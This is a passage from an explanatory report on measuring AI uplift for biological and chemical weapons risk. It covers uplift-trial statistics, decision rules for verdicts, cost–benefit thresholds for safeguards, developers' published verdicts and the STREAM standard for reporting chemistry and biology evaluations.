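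These figures cover only the people with models. Wrong advice can explain the lack of uplift only if it left people worse off than searching the web did. In the comparison group, 14 people made both plasmids without AI advice. To compare the two groups, an evaluator would need to know how many people in the comparison group also chose the wrong DNA.

### Whether better advice would bring better results

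Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. The trial's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much greater.

If all 60 people who asked for materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have made both plasmids instead of 12. That would have raised the group's success rate from 16 per cent, slightly below the comparison group's 18 per cent, to 32 per cent. But if everyone who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench even with correct advice, the rate would have stayed at 16 per cent.

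The effect on the core tasks would be smaller, because only 14 of the 77 people with models produced the virus. Even if everyone had succeeded at cloning, at most 18 per cent of the group could have completed all three tasks, unless the time saved on cloning had helped more people produce the virus. That would still be more than three times the 5 per cent who did. An evaluator who wants to know how much difference better advice would make therefore has to look at the other tasks as well as the one the models got wrong.

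In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA, so the result did not depend on a novice's manual skill. The first versions of the program contained errors, such as the wrong name for a piece of equipment, but the model corrected them after receiving the error messages. The robot then assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs, though with so few runs the true success rate could be as low as 29 per cent. Software also reports many mistakes immediately, whereas a novice growing cells may wait days to find out that something went wrong.

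The advice models gave in 2026 may also not be right in general. In the cloning tests by Sivakumar and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra failed to solve 14 of the 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. It failed mainly because it skipped checks that an experienced biologist would make routinely, and rarely because it lacked basic knowledge. A novice would not know that the checks were missing. Those tasks were deliberately difficult, while Hong and colleagues had simplified theirs. A 2026 model could therefore answer the trial's question correctly and still mislead a novice on a harder one.

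Better advice probably improves results where people fail because they chose the wrong plan, as they often did in cloning. It can do less for the 17 people who had a workable plan and still failed, unless the model can also identify what went wrong.

### The cost of finding out

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models from 2026, and only a new trial can show how much these newer models help. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study as models improve.

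The first trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR compares this with its estimates for two question sets, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can rerun a question set on every new model, which they can't do with a trial. But METR points out that most question sets are useful only briefly, because models now beat them within months. It considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial well, and suggests that AI companies could share the cost.

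A trial would need about 317 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. That is four times as many people in total as the first trial had, and at the same cost per person it would cost almost $8 million. The actual cost should be lower, since METR says most of the costs are fixed.

Whether a bigger trial is worth the money depends on how large an effect would change a decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the study found fivefold uplift. Fivefold uplift would raise the success rate from 6.6 to 33 per cent, which a trial of the original size would almost certainly detect. A trial of that size would also have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise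 of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a result that would matter for policy.

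## Reaching and reporting a verdict

Suppose graders give the electroporation reply 9 out of 10 for correctness, 9 for detail and 0 for feasibility, because the school has no pulse machine. The average is 6, which makes the reply look fairly useful, although the pupils can't use it at all. Evaluators should first look for a finding that rules out uplift whatever the other scores are, rather than average the scores.

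A critical error, an impossible step or a baseline that works just as well can each show that an answer is no real help to a user. A critical error leaves the user without a working procedure, unless they notice and fix it. An impossible step stops this user from finishing, but someone with better equipment might manage it. If people do just as well with the baseline, the model adds nothing for them, but only a trial large enough to detect a material difference can establish that.

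| Answers | Steps | Comparison with the baseline | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical errors that users don't notice | Any | Not measured | No working procedure from these answers, though follow-up questions might repair them |
| Correct | One is impossible even with the model | Not measured | This user can't finish, but a better-equipped one might |
| Correct | All possible | Interval excludes a material gain | No material uplift over this baseline |
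| Correct | All possible | Interval includes both zero and a material gain | Undecided |
| Correct | All possible | Not measured | Reason to run a trial, but no evidence of uplift yet |
| Some critical errors | All possible | Whole interval lies above the material gain | Material uplift, despite the errors |

Amazon's rule also avoids averaging. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model provides uplift only if it exceeds all their criteria, so expert-level instruction can't make up for plans no better than those written with a search engine.

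Averages can also hide how often a model refuses. Jin and colleagues report a separate entry for each stage of misuse, and for harmful requests they report both how often the model doesn't comply and how serious its answers are when it does. Suppose one model helps with 10 per cent of harmful requests and its answers average 80 out of 100 for severity, while another helps with 80 per cent and averages 10. Multiplying the share of requests each model helps with by its average severity gives 8 for both. But if both are open-weight, the first is more worrying, because users can remove its refusals and get its more severe answers.

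### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators can rule out danger when a model fails a test that is much easier than the real task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60 per cent on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. A model that scores lower almost certainly can't give expert help in a laboratory, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it can, so evaluators would need to test it further.

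Passing and failing a test are not equally strong evidence, as some invented probabilities show. Before an easy test, an evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can give dangerous help. A model with that ability would fail the test 2 per cent of the time, and a model without it would fail 60 per cent of the time.

| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% |
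| It fails | 1.4% |
| It passes | 51% |
| It passes, but 95 per cent of harmless models now pass too | 31% |

Failing a test is nearly conclusive evidence that a model can't give real help to someone who means harm, but only if the evaluator tried hard to get good answers. Otherwise, the model may have failed because it refused or because the prompt was poor. Passing doesn't establish that the model can give such help, and evaluators learn almost nothing from a pass once nearly all models pass.

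To conclude that a model is dangerous, evaluators need evidence that people succeed because of it, ideally from an uplift trial in which the assisted group clearly does better.

Most current evidence leaves it uncertain whether a model would be a real help to someone who means harm. Leading models pass the tests that could have cleared them had they failed, and the largest laboratory trial was compatible with both no benefit and a doubling of success. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI adds that models soon reach the top scores on public question sets, and that existing tests show little more than that the risk is plausible.

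*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for reporting results that often look strong and then concluding, usually without explaining why, that the model isn't too dangerous. The reason might be that a later step is too hard for a novice, but readers can't assess that argument unless the company makes it.

### What each mistake would cost

When the evidence is inconclusive, the right decision depends on the consequences of being wrong. A developer can loosen its safeguards after a false alarm, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, even if evaluators later discover a danger they missed.

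Let p be the chance that the uplift is material, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Safeguards are the better choice on average when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above about 9 per cent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1 per cent, and hardly any evidence could bring p that low. A developer who used that cut-off would restrict nearly every capable model, including many harmless ones.

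The formula also assumes that safeguards prevent all the expected harm. If they prevented only half, the cut-off in the first example would rise from 9 to 17 per cent. Evaluators should therefore estimate how likely the harm is and how much of it the safeguards would prevent.

### An invented case from start to finish

An evaluator uses the plasmid exercise as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. The chosen user is an adult with one college biology course who works at home, and the baseline is web search without AI. Before the study, the evaluator decides that uplift is material if the model raises by at least ten percentage points the share of such people who grow the right colonies within two weeks.

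| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Average of 8.6 out of 10 for 40 protocols |
| Grader agreement | Same pass or fail verdict on 34 of 40 protocols |
| Feasibility | Every step is possible at home, but only 60 per cent of users could get the materials (range 40 to 80) |
| Trial, with materials supplied | 42 of 120 people succeed with the model and 26 of 120 with search |

The two graders worked blind. Each passed 29 of the 40 protocols, and their kappa is about 0.62. Both passed the same 26, and a third expert passed four of the six they disagreed on, so 30 are free of critical errors. Even if all six had failed, 65 per cent would still have passed, so critical errors don't defeat the claim of uplift.

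In the trial, the success rate is 35 per cent with the model and 21.7 per cent without it, a difference of 13.3 points (95 per cent interval 2.1 to 24.6). An evaluator who stopped here might report material uplift because the difference is more than ten points.

But the trial supplied the materials, and the rule covers people who have to get their own. The experts think the model wouldn't help them do so. If 60 per cent of users can get the materials and those users benefit as much as the participants did, the gain among all users is 13.3 × 0.6, or 8 points, with an interval from about 1 to 15.

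If 60 per cent of users can get the materials, the gain among all users reaches ten points only when the true difference in the trial was at least 16.7 points (10 / 0.6). The chance of that is about 28 per cent, assuming the evaluator had no prior reason to expect one size of effect over another. The chance falls to 2 per cent if only 40 per cent of users can get the materials, and rises to 56 per cent if 80 per cent can.

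The verdict might read: "The model almost certainly helps beginners who have the materials (99 per cent confidence). The gain among all users is probably below ten points, but we put the chance of a material gain at 28 per cent, with a range from 2 to 56 per cent. We can't rule out material uplift." For a dangerous procedure, safeguards would then be the better choice if a missed danger were at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The best next study would measure how many people could get the materials, since the verdict depends so much on that estimate.

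### How developers have decided

In July 2025, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model needed AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. The evidence included the small planning trial that Deloitte scored, tests by experts and several question sets. Epoch AI considered the precaution largely justified because the tests were inconclusive.

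Anthropic's later verdicts distinguish between known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same classification in September 2026. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards simply because it could not rule out a capability. The same standard might have led to a different verdict on Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons, given the doubts Anthropic expressed in *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

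*Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's evaluations, describes how the company's February 2026 policy put less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This change lets the company weigh evidence that doesn't fit a simple rule, but makes it harder for outsiders to know which result would have changed the verdict.

Outsiders also can't easily repeat the human tests behind the verdict on Mythos 5.1, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of them. As far as MCNAIR knows, Anthropic introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, with an earlier model.

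After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model, retested it and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper by Gupta and colleagues, who include staff of Nemesys Insights, doesn't give the retest's scores or number of participants in its main text. Those figures matter because the rule can miss real effects, so a model that was no safer might also have stayed within the thresholds the second time.

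In November 2026, Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons. For biology, it relied on question sets, design tasks, refusal tests, outside testing and its trial with 20 people. Beam did better than the human reference on all four question sets:

| Question set | Beam | Human reference | Beam's rank among 13 open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
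| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52.0% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |

These scores can't rule out dangerous help. They fit the "Limited" rating because Reflection AI defines it as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models, and several of those had similar scores. The rating therefore means Beam adds little to what people can already download, which could be true even if all 13 models were dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues call this problem with a moving baseline "ratcheting".

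Reflection AI had less evidence on chemistry. It relied on WMDP-Chem, which tests only knowledge, and on outside testing. Beam answered 62.4 per cent of the WMDP-Chem questions correctly, while the other models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent.

Anthropic uses the word "limited" differently. It considers the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it says this judgement is uncertain. Anthropic compares what those people could do with and without the model, whereas Reflection AI compares its model with other models. A reader who saw only the word could easily think the two verdicts mean the same thing.

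In all these cases, the company made the final decision about its own model. Outsiders wrote questions, scored plans or ran some of the tests, which gives readers more reason to trust those parts. Their involvement doesn't show that an independent evaluator with the same evidence would have reached the same verdict.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version covers question sets and similar tests in chemistry and biology, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

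| Group | Criteria | What a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The user and harm in question, the scores that would count for or against danger, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who graded the answers and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts and tools used |
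| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, intervals, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people scored, who they were and how long they had, or why there was no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review and any disagreements |

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for providing only the minimum, and no points for providing less. The information must be in the report itself, even if it is already in the paper that introduced the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

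The most useful criterion for judging a verdict covers what would have changed the conclusion. In the standard's invented example, a company tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five things happen. One is that novices gain 30 percentage points, and another is that more than half of an expert panel asks for stronger safeguards. The company can change its mind later, but it has to admit it.

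*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so the comparison counts 23 criteria. At least one report fully satisfied each of eight criteria, and at least one partly satisfied each of another eight. None satisfied the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

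Individual tests scored lower than this combined result. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test of Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best-reported test of Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

Missing details about a test could change how a reader understood its results. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had used an easier format, with one correct choice per question. The equal scores suggested no progress, but when SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

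Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When the reviewers added human scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others, although the experts took one test in a harder format than the model did.

The three reviewers had all helped to write STREAM, so they weren't independent judges of whether its criteria are the right ones. But two of them usually graded each test separately before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. The results cover only one season and three companies that were already unusually open. Reporting has improved in at least some respects since then. For example, Reflection AI gives the number of questions, the scoring method, a human reference and the test's limitations for each of Beam's biology question sets.

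STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are or whether the model is safe, so a company could get full marks for describing a worthless test perfectly. The first version leaves out uplift trials, which provide the most direct evidence. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on these trials and point evaluators to the reporting guidelines for clinical trials.

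### Publishing enough without helping an attacker

Evaluators can safely publish most of what a reader needs to check a verdict, including who took part, what the baseline contained, how many people succeeded in each group, how well the graders agreed and which decision rule they fixed in advance. They should withhold working procedures, full rubrics for harmful tasks and conversations that contain useful instructions.

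Evaluators also need to take care when describing failures, because an attacker could use a list of every critical error in a dangerous protocol to correct it. Evaluators can instead publish the number of critical errors and say whether the intended user would probably have noticed them.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing a sample question with the sensitive parts blacked out, along with its difficulty relative to the rest of the test. Readers can then see whether the question requires a fact or a long plan. Evaluators can also publish a harmless task in full, with its rubric and a graded answer, so others can check the method.

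If some details must stay secret, the standard lets a company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The company then loses no marks for leaving the details out. The body should describe what it did in its statement, because regrading a sample of the original answers is a much stronger check than reading the company's summary.
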